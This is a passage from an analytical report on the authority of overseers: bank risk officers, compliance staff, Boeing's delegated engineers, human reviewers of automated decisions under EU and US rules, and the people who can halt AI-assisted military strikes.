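The study's main outcome was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7 per cent across the sample. For each standard deviation increase on the index, tail risk was 5.4 per cent lower when comparing different banks and 13.2 per cent lower when comparing each bank with itself in other years. So a bank scoring one standard deviation higher would lose about 4.4 or 4.1 per cent of its value on a bad day, instead of 4.7. Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and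 about 11 per cent lower tail risk during the crisis.

Most of the pay figures for risk officers are estimates. Banks had to disclose pay only for their top five executives, who included the risk officer in only about a fifth of cases. For other risk officers, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a salary just below that of the fifth-best-paid executive. If a bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay where they could. They argue that overstating risk officers' pay makes a link with risk harder to find, which may be right. But in most cases the ratio measures how much more the chief executive earns than the other executives, so a low score may reflect a dominant chief executive rather than a weak risk officer.

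They also tested the pay ratio and the quality of the board's risk committee separately. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with a better committee, and higher profits mainly with the pay ratio. Over the longer period, the pay ratio predicted lower tail risk only in comparisons between banks. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure had a clear effect on its own. Their evidence therefore supports the whole package more strongly than higher pay for the risk officer alone.

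A lender that plans to sell its mortgages to investors has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) studied this problem in *Financial regulation and securitization*, measuring a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of the top five executives. Lenders whose risk managers had a larger share originated mortgages with lower default rates, but a strong risk department only partly offset the incentive to lend carelessly.

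A risk officer's standing can also fall when it is most needed. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, the share of banks whose risk officer was an executive officer fell from 63 per cent in 2005 to 49 per cent in 2007, just as the mortgage boom was ending. They also found that shareholders of banks with high scores earned better returns in the crisis years but not in normal ones, so investors had little reason to insist on a powerful risk officer during a boom.

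### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whether a bank's performance in the crisis depended on whom its risk officer reported to. They reasoned that a chief executive who wants growth may neglect a risk officer's warnings, but a risk officer who reports to the board can bypass the chief executive. Using 2006 data on reporting lines at 85 US banks, they compared the banks' performance after allowing for size, capital and other differences.

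| Position of the chief risk officer in 2006 | Banks | Difference in share return, July 2007 to December 2008 | Difference in return on equity, 2007 and 2008 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sits on the executive board | 31 | −4 points (could be chance) | +0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Reports to the board of directors | 7 | +24 points | +9.5 points |
| Reports to the chief executive | 6 | −28 points | −16.6 points |

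Having a risk officer on the executive board, the measure closest to organisational level, made no clear difference. It made no clear difference to share returns in the wider sample of 372 banks either. All six risk officers who reported to the chief executive sat on the executive board, and their banks did worst.

These differences are very large for a detail of the organisation chart, given that the average bank among the 85 lost 26 per cent of its share value. But they rest on 13 banks, so one or two unusual ones could change them a great deal. Most of the other banks either had no chief risk officer or had a head of risk who reported to somebody else, often the finance chief.

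Banks with a risk committee on the board did worse than banks without one unless the committee met often. Aebi and colleagues estimate that it had to meet about seven times a year for the two groups' share returns to match. Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. A risk officer who reports to such a board instead of the chief executive may therefore face the same pressure from the board.

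### Cautious banks and powerful risk officers

None of these results shows that powerful risk officers made banks safer. A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also give its risk officer a large salary and influence with the board. If so, promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would change little.

Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this in their own data. Banks that suffered badly in 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debts, had weaker risk departments than other banks for the next decade and did not strengthen them any faster. Aggressive banks apparently stayed aggressive, and a lasting difference like that could produce a misleading correlation.

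The link held when each bank was compared with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between banks. But that comparison doesn't account for a change in a bank's attitude to risk, such as when a new chief executive cuts risky lending and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for something that would strengthen a bank's risk department without affecting its risks in any other way. Most banks improved their risk departments between 1998 and 2000, and they used the average improvement at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's later score. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk.

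The method works only if changes at similar banks had no other connection with a bank's later risks. That is doubtful, because in 1999 Congress allowed banks into new lines of business, and banks of the same size may have responded in similar ways. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain all of their result. Aebi and colleagues had no comparable test and write that they couldn't find a valid one. They measured reporting lines before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines, but a cautious culture could have influenced both.

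A better test came after the crisis, when the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 led to rules that required US banking groups with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some already had them and others had to create them. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three colleagues compared these two sets of banks, and also compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. They found that neither the committee nor the officer had a measurable effect on risk.

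This is the strongest evidence against taking the earlier correlations at face value, although it tests something slightly different. The law forced banks to create a post, and a bank that didn't want a risk officer could appoint a weak one. Ellul and Yerramilli had already suggested that banks might appoint risk managers to satisfy regulators and leave the real power with the trading desks. The experiment counts against the idea that a title is enough, but it didn't test what would happen if a reluctant bank had to give its risk officer real authority.

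Lower risk may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), René Stulz and three colleagues likewise found that new risk committees did not reduce risk on average, but they argued that a committee can be valuable without making a bank safer. It may serve to ensure that the bank takes only the risks its directors have chosen.

### Wells Fargo's risk officer in the branches

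Wells Fargo had the highest pre-crisis score of the 72 banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's study. It also had one of the best-known compliance failures in American banking. To meet demanding sales targets, some staff in its retail arm, the Community Bank, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to settle with regulators and the city of Los Angeles.

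In April 2017, after their own investigation, the bank's independent directors reported that people inside the bank had noticed the problem very early. Internal investigators handled 63 cases of staff gaming the sales targets in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004, when they suggested reducing or dropping the targets. But the Community Bank's risk officer reported to the head of the Community Bank, who was committed to the sales targets. The risk officer had only a secondary reporting line to the chief risk officer of the whole company.

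The chief risk officer was a senior executive, but he had limited authority over the Community Bank and relied on its own risk officer for information about it. The directors found that she had played the problem down. They also described a culture in which head office deferred to the business units, which the chief executive encouraged to run themselves. In May 2015, managers told the board's risk committee that 230 employees had lost their jobs. More than a year later, the directors learned from the settlement that the number was about 5,300.

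So the warnings failed at the third step, which was to reach someone who could decide to act. Promoting the Community Bank's risk officer would probably not have helped, because she was already senior and trusted by her boss, whose targets were the problem. The bank later moved the risk staff in its business units into a central department.

Wells Fargo's high score was defensible, because the index describes the top of a bank, where Wells Fargo looked strong. The index is also meant to predict sudden large losses in the stock market, which are a different kind of harm from thousands of small frauds in the branches. Still, the example shows that a powerful chief risk officer may know little if the embedded officers answer to somebody else.

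### Credit Suisse and a limit that nobody enforced

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when one client, Archegos Capital Management, collapsed. Archegos invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang, and used contracts with several banks to bet heavily on a few companies' shares while putting up little of its own money. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated the loss for the bank's board and published its report in July 2021.

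Unlike Wells Fargo, Credit Suisse had good information about the danger. A team of risk managers embedded in the business that served hedge funds watched Archegos, and so did a credit risk department outside that business, which reported up its own chain to the chief risk officer. Both could see that Archegos was far above its limits. During 2020, the bank's estimate of what it could lose on Archegos reached at least ten times the permitted $20 million.

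The bank also had the power to act. In 2019, it let Archegos reduce the deposit on its bets to 7.5 per cent of their value in return for the right to demand more at three days' notice, a right it never used. The embedded risk managers proposed a safer arrangement in February 2021, but Archegos kept putting off the discussion. A committee of senior managers discussed the client on 8 March but did not insist on a deadline. Between 11 March and the collapse, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion in gains on its bets and let it add $1.48 billion of new ones.

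Paul, Weiss found that staff treated breaches of limits as routine and were reluctant to have difficult conversations with the client or senior colleagues, but it found no fraud. After the head of the embedded team died, the bank replaced him with someone from sales who had managed the relationship with Archegos. Cost cuts had driven many experienced people out of the risk department, which left junior staff to challenge a profitable business. Nobody took the matter to the bank's top executives until the week of the collapse.

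The chief risk officer had a strong formal position. She sat on the executive board, and a 2017 circular from the Swiss regulator FINMA, reproduced by KPMG, gives a bank's board of directors the power to appoint and remove the chief risk officer. But her standing could not help if nobody told her about Archegos. The staff who did know had a separate reporting line and didn't use their authority.

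The incentives of the business don't fully explain this either. Credit Suisse earned only about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, against a possible loss of billions. In the models of failed independence, an overseer gives way when someone else has a lot to gain. Here, most people involved seem to have assumed that the client would eventually agree to better terms. A rule that stopped new trades once a client had exceeded its limit for a set number of days would not have required anyone to have the nerve to intervene.

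### Boeing's employees with the regulator's powers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so it lets selected Boeing employees approve designs and aircraft on its behalf. Their sign-off is required, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them. They resemble an AI company's own safety reviewers more than a bank's risk officers do, because they judge a product that their colleagues want to release.

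The FAA used to appoint such engineers itself, and they reported directly to it. From 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported through its managers. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of them said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House of Representatives' transport committee published these figures in 2020, in its report on the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 delegated employees, and about a third described similar problems.

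The surveys record what people felt, and the second sample was very small, so they can't show how often an engineer approved something unsafe because of pressure. But nearly three in ten people with a formal veto were afraid to report pressure over how they used it, so the veto had not removed the personal risk of objecting.

After the crashes, Congress made it illegal to interfere with these employees and required the FAA to approve each of them. Boeing also took the engineers out of the reporting lines of the managers whose projects they checked. After more than 250 interviews, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that the new arrangement had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not eliminated them, since Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings it used to decide whom to lay off.

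This is unusually direct evidence that changing who someone reports to does not necessarily change who controls their career. The engineers had new bosses, but the company's ordinary systems for pay and redundancy still applied to them. The pressure also continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed one of the delegated staff to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, even though the staff member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the required standards.

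### Should compliance report to the general counsel?

Companies disagree about whether a compliance officer should work for the *general counsel*, the company's top lawyer. The case for separating them is that their duties can conflict. A general counsel defends the company and may want to limit what people write down or disclose about a problem, while a compliance officer is supposed to find out what happened and stop it from happening again. If the officer reports to the lawyer, the board may hear only the lawyer's version.

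This argument has gained the most acceptance in American health care. In 2003 Senator Charles Grassley criticised the "stench of conflict" at Tenet, a hospital company whose general counsel was also its compliance chief. When Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009 to settle claims about how it had marketed its drugs, the government required it to have a compliance officer who was not subordinate to the general counsel. The health department's inspector general now advises all health care companies to have their compliance officers report to the chief executive or the board, and to keep them out of the legal department.

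Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, argued the opposite in *Don't Divorce the GC and Compliance Officer* (2010). He wrote that deciding what the law requires is legal work, and that two departments with overlapping duties will duplicate each other's work or compete. Another argument is that a compliance officer who persuades the general counsel gains a powerful ally, since most general counsels report to the chief executive. A compliance officer outside the legal department may be independent but have nobody senior to back them. In the United States, a lawyer who directs an internal investigation can often keep its contents confidential, which may make staff and managers more willing to speak openly.

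A good general counsel lowers the threshold for objecting by making a compliance officer's objection more likely to succeed. A bad one makes objecting more personally damaging for the officer and may suppress the objection. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the general counsel took part in the decision the officer is questioning. A lawyer who has already approved a marketing plan will find it awkward to hear from a subordinate that the plan is illegal.

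The bank studies don't settle the dispute over moving compliance from the general counsel to the chief executive, because they compare risk officers who report to the board with those who report to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues' results suggest that the move might not be an improvement, though six banks are a weak basis for saying so. The chief executive could still dismiss the compliance officer, and most compliance officers have no equivalent of the European Union law that protects data protection officers from dismissal for doing their job.

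Some companies compromise by keeping the compliance officer under the general counsel but giving the officer regular private meetings with the board. US sentencing guidelines encourage this by expecting whoever runs a compliance programme day to day to have direct access to the board. The officer can then raise an objection without the general counsel's permission, but the general counsel still writes the officer's appraisal and may well guess what the meeting was about.

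## How much authority do people who check AI decisions day to day have?

Most people who check AI decisions are far less senior than a chief risk officer. They are clerks, nurses and case managers who look at one output at a time and decide whether to accept it. But rejecting an output can mean defying a manager, who may have bought the system, set targets around it or insisted on approving every override. Several laws now require organisations to give such reviewers authority, though they leave that authority largely undefined.

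### "Authority" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act splits the duty between two organisations. The company that supplies a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official web edition of the current text, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
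- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation that uses the system, the *deployer*, then chooses the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must therefore choose someone who is allowed to press the working stop button that the supplier has to provide.

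The Act does not define this authority. On a narrow reading, it means permission to reject an output or halt the system. On a broader one, the overseer also needs enough standing for the decision to hold when a manager objects. The word "necessary" favours the broader reading, since overseers can hardly do the job if managers reverse every stop. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and neither article sets a minimum rank, a reporting line or any protection from dismissal. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator. The organisation bears that duty, and the article doesn't specify whether the overseer or the overseer's boss decides.

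The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it, so either can block action by not agreeing. But nothing prevents an organisation from pairing a junior employee with their own boss. The rule also has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

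The authority requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier delayed it, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

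Official guidance does not yet define how much authority is enough. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission also planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on deployers' obligations, which would be the natural place for a definition. Without one, each deployer has to decide for itself.

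### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

EU data protection law already has a test for whether human review is real. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can avoid this rule by involving a person, but *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that, under EU guidelines, this involvement must be more than symbolic. The reviewer must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision.

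In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in a case against Uber, which had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company's defence was that software flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information. The team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. The lower court had accepted that these people were really deciding, but the appeal court found their reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act", as the barrister Turner (2023) reports.

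Three of the four drivers won. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. Uber also gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview first, which made it plausible that a person had decided.

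The reviewers had formal authority to clear a driver, but Uber lost because it couldn't show that they had ever seriously considered doing so. A company may therefore need evidence that its reviewers have real authority, and it could start with a record of the drivers they cleared. The outcome of the case did not depend on what would have happened to a reviewer who cleared too many. The test exists to protect the driver, so a reviewer's fear of the boss matters only if it stops the review from being genuine.

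Failing the test can be expensive. In October 2023 a Dutch court held Uber liable for nearly €600,000 in penalties for not explaining the dismissals as ordered, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million. Uber had deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings with no human involvement, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case. Uber disputes the decision, points to human reviews in its policies and plans to appeal, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A foundation acting for drivers is also suing Uber, alleging that it sets pay and allocates rides without human involvement (Rechtspraak, *Stichting WIE International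 v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*).

Fines this large give executives a reason to want reviewers who can change a decision. But they could also lead a company to document its reviews more thoroughly without giving reviewers any more authority.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, a newer law that covers only companies like Uber, requires platforms to give the people who oversee automated decisions enough authority to reject them. It also protects those people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job, whereas the AI Act does not protect overseers from removal. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to know how well it works.

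Overseers may find this protection hard to use. If a driver shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for asserting their rights under the directive, the platform has to prove it had another reason. The directive has no matching rule for overseers, so an overseer who loses a post in a reorganisation, as Dana did, might have to prove the platform's motive unless national law is more generous.

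### Who may waive safeguards in a US agency

US federal rules set a minimum rank for chief AI officers, who are well above the people who check individual outputs. Under a memorandum the White House's budget office issued in April 2025, a large agency's officer must be a senior executive, and a smaller agency's must be at least a GS-15, the top grade on the ordinary civil service pay scale.

The memorandum also sets minimum safeguards for *high-impact* uses, in which an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to apply them or stop using the system.

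The chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system only after concluding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office and publish a summary.

This gives the officer a strong formal position. A programme manager who wants to skip the testing needs a signature from someone senior, and if the officer does nothing, the safeguard stays. But the officer also has a duty to promote AI, and the memorandum gives the officer no special protection against removal. An agency head who wants a waiver could replace a reluctant officer with a more willing one. The memorandum requires training for the caseworker who reviews the system's outputs, but it sets no minimum rank.

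### Three workplaces where staff could say no

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups. The group determined what help a person could get, and people in the third group got little. The program was a simple scoring system based on a questionnaire, not modern AI, but clerks could accept or change its result, like anyone reviewing an automated recommendation. They changed it in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

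Researchers working with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported several reasons. Clerks had little time for each case, many believed the program was objective, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if a change turned out to be a mistake. The official rate would also miss any clerk who got a different result by adjusting the questionnaire answers. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling, and the government abolished the profiling the following year.

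American nurses have described more direct limits. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe thought the alert was wrong because the patient's leukaemia could explain the blood results behind it. According to the article, she needed a doctor's approval to depart from the hospital's sepsis procedure and could face discipline if she did so and was wrong. She drew blood for testing, and the patient did not have sepsis.

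The same article cited a survey of 1,042 nurses by their union, National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against the patient's interest. Of those nurses, 17 per cent said they could reject the recommendation themselves, 34 per cent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 per cent could not reject it. The union campaigns against some uses of AI in hospitals, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more willing to respond. The survey doesn't show how often nurses asked for permission or how often they got it.

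Requiring approval can be reasonable, because an unnecessary blood test is usually a small harm, while missing sepsis can kill. But under this procedure, the nurse risks discipline if she wrongly rejects an alert and faces no penalty if she follows a wrong one.

The most serious allegations concern UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the news site STAT, citing internal documents and interviews with former employees, reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the prediction, and later within 1 per cent.

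Patients' families sued the same month. They allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that employees who departed from its predictions faced discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to decide coverage. It says nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that its medical staff decide coverage under Medicare's rules. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

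No public figure shows how often naviHealth staff rejected a prediction, but the alleged target would have left them little room to do so. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average across many patients, a case manager could allow one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays. Either way, case managers could have had the formal authority to disagree but rarely been able to use it.

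### Why do reviewers accept so much?

A low rejection rate may mean that the system is usually right, that reviewers trust it too much to notice its errors, or that they notice the errors but are afraid to object. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which. In the invented figures below, each explanation produces exactly the Polish rate, assuming reviewers never reject a correct recommendation.

| Explanation | Recommendations that are wrong | Errors that reviewers notice | Noticed errors that they reject | Rejection rate |
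|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is right | 0.58% | 100% | 100% | 0.58% |
| Reviewers trust it too much | 10% | 5.8% | 100% | 0.58% |
| Reviewers fear their managers | 10% | 58% | 10% | 0.58% |

Anyone who wants to improve oversight needs to know which row describes their workplace. In the third row, training reviewers to spot every error would raise the rejection rate only from 0.58 to 1 per cent, because they would still let nine in ten errors through. Protecting reviewers from reprisals would have just as little effect in the second row.

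The published evidence on the three cases leaves the question open. In Poland, clerks' belief in the program's objectivity supports the second explanation and their worries about supervisors support the third, but the rejection rate doesn't show how many cases each explains. Lack of time also complicates the question, because a clerk who never reads the file will miss errors even without trusting the program.

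The explanation is clearer for Beebe, who says she noticed the error but the procedure stopped her from acting on it. Sepsis alerts can also be wrong very often. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model at a Michigan hospital in 2021, only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. So accuracy can't explain why a nurse follows nearly every such alert, although she may reasonably think that each one deserves a test.

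The families in the UnitedHealth case allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal denials, and that more than 90 per cent of the appealed denials are reversed. If both numbers are right, appeals have shown that about 0.18 per cent of all denials were wrong. We can't use the reversal rate to estimate how many of the other 99.8 per cent were wrong, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

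People do not always defer to computers. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Most of those alerts came from simple rules, and many were trivial. But clinicians could usually dismiss them with a click, which suggests that the effort and personal risk of rejecting a recommendation affect how often people do it.

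Three kinds of data would separate the explanations:

1. *How often the system is wrong.* Independent experts would recheck a random sample of its recommendations, including the ones that reviewers accepted.
2. *What reviewers notice.* They would record their own decision in private, where no manager could see it. Planting known errors would also work, provided that reviewers had enough time to look.
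3. *What they dare to do.* The organisation would randomly vary whether managers could see each rejection, or whether it needed their approval. If reviewers rejected more when nobody was watching, fear would be the likely reason.

The closest study comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the tool show the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

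This is encouraging because it shows reviewers can catch real errors at work, and that an approval rule doesn't necessarily stop them from objecting. But the researchers could not vary the approval rule at random, so they couldn't measure how many more recommendations staff would have rejected without it. A child welfare supervisor may also be easier to persuade than one who has to meet a target for length of stay. No published study seems to combine all three kinds of data for one workplace.

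### What managers have to do before staff step in

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI result only if their organisation protects or even encourages that choice. In one of his examples, a plant operator gets an AI warning that a pump is about to fail. She has a spare ready, so she ignores the warning to test the prediction. That could be a sensible experiment, but an operator who expects to be blamed for any breakdown would replace the pump.

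Herrmann says managers should first settle who may intervene, in which situations and how, and inform any other departments that an intervention might affect. Team leaders should prepare staff to reject or adjust results and back them when they do. Staff also need to know that colleagues and supervisors will recognise the effort. Participants in the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues similarly needed a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities.

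Managers can also make stepping in less drastic. People avoid an emergency stop because restarting can be slow and expensive, so Herrmann wants systems that let staff briefly interrupt or adjust a process, which then resumes by itself. Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic brakes near motorway slip roads, where cars cutting in can trigger them, then forget to switch them back on. A button that paused automatic braking for a fixed time would avoid both problems. A short, reversible pause is also easier for a junior overseer to defend to a boss than a shutdown.

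He describes six levels of intervention, from rejecting or delaying a single decision, through changing the data or rules behind it, to changing how the system handles several linked cases. He ranks them by mental effort, but the higher ones would usually need more authority too, because they affect other people's work. The Polish clerks could change only one person's profile at a time, so if they thought the program treated a whole group unfairly, they had to correct each profile or persuade someone more senior to change the scoring.

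Herrmann has no data showing that these measures increase justified rejections, and notes that nobody has yet built a complete system of the kind he proposes. Some of his advice could also backfire. He wants staff to record each intervention and the reason for it, and managers to assess whether it was reasonable and whether the AI needs changing. These records would help an organisation find faults in the AI, but a manager with a target could also use them to find the employees who reject it most.

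His suggestion that staff consider what they would decide before seeing the AI's proposal seems easier to test. If they recorded that decision where their managers couldn't see it, the organisation could compare it with what they did next. If staff often disagreed in private but then accepted the proposal, the organisation would know where to ask why. The pattern alone would not prove that they were afraid, since the AI might have persuaded them.

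## Who in a military command can stop an AI-assisted operation?

A military command divides the work of checking an AI system's recommendation among analysts, advisers, lawyers, commanders and operators, and each of them sees only part of the case for a strike. A nurse or a job-centre clerk usually checks a recommendation alone. The main American targeting system, the Maven Smart System made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images with other surveillance data and suggests possible targets.

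### From detection to strike

A strike on a fixed site, such as a barracks, typically goes through six steps, which can take months. When the target is moving, a command may have to complete them in minutes.

1. *Detection.* Maven or an analyst picks out a possible target in images, intercepted signals or an existing database. Analysts are often sergeants, junior officers or civilians, and they can reject a suggestion or mark it as doubtful.
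2. *Development.* Analysts gather evidence that the site is what they think it is, and compare it with a list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. They can decline to validate it.
3. *Civilian-harm assessment.* Staff estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. An adviser can recommend a smaller weapon, another time of day or no strike at all.
4. *Legal review.* A lawyer, anywhere from a captain in a small unit to a colonel at a regional command, advises whether the strike would be lawful.
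5. *Approval.* A commander accepts or refuses the target. The four-star head of a regional command can delegate this decision to lower-ranking officers.
6. *Execution.* A pilot, drone crew or controller on the ground can often abort if the scene looks wrong. A ship's crew firing a cruise missile at distant coordinates can't see the target at all.

The power to stop a strike doesn't rise steadily with rank. A sergeant who won't validate a target, or who aborts an attack, can halt the strike at least until a superior gives the job to someone else, while a colonel giving legal advice has to persuade the commander to stop it.

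AI affects the first two steps most. If analysts start to treat Maven's suggestions as already checked, the command loses one of the points where someone could object, even though no rule has changed.

### Three signatures for an autonomous weapon

The rules are stricter for weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before use.

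Each of the three therefore holds a veto and can use it by not signing. But in cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. An under secretary who can't persuade a colleague to sign could try to bypass that colleague this way. Lawyers and testers sit on a working group that advises the reviewers, but their signatures aren't required.

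The review has large gaps. It exempts weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The directive as a whole covers only weapons. Software that suggests a target to an analyst therefore seems to need none of the three signatures, and neither does a conventional missile aimed at that target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

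It is hard to know whether anyone has ever used the veto. Before the 2023 revision, the official in charge of the policy confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review (FedScoop, *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). After the revision, officials would not say which weapons had gone through the review (DefenseScoop, 2023). Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver, explain changes to the directive within 30 days and report every year on the approval of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

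The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It does not address whether the three signatures should still be required.

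Another weakness, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, is that nobody has formally defined the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the directive demands. American officials have defended the vagueness by saying that the right level depends on the situation. But an overseer who objects that a weapon allows too little human judgment has no fixed standard to cite when a superior disagrees.

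### A board for removing barriers

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo to make the military "AI-first". *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight that uses the department's new secondary name, reports that the memo calls for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The memo lists "blockers" to overcome, including testing, certification, contracting and *authorisations to operate*, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

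An official report of Hegseth's speech on the strategy, carried by the military college Air University, describes a "barrier removal SWAT team" with the same power, which can also raise delays with the deputy secretary. Hegseth said the department would treat barriers such as testing "as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". His argument is reasonable, because soldiers can die waiting for a tool that would have protected them, and a security office that takes a year over a routine approval may not be making anyone safer. But the board can also override a correct objection.

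| What someone wants to do | Who can block it | Who can clear the block |
|---|---|---|
| Develop or use an autonomous weapon | Any one of the three required signatories | The deputy secretary, by a waiver |
| Run new AI software without the usual tests or security approval | The official responsible for the test or approval | The Barrier Removal Board, if no statute requires the step |
| Skip operational tests that a statute requires | The testing office, by refusing to approve the test plan | Congress, by changing the law |
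| Strike a target | The commander with authority over it | A more senior commander |
| Strike a target that a lawyer or adviser opposes | Nobody, unless the commander agrees with the objection | No clearance needed |

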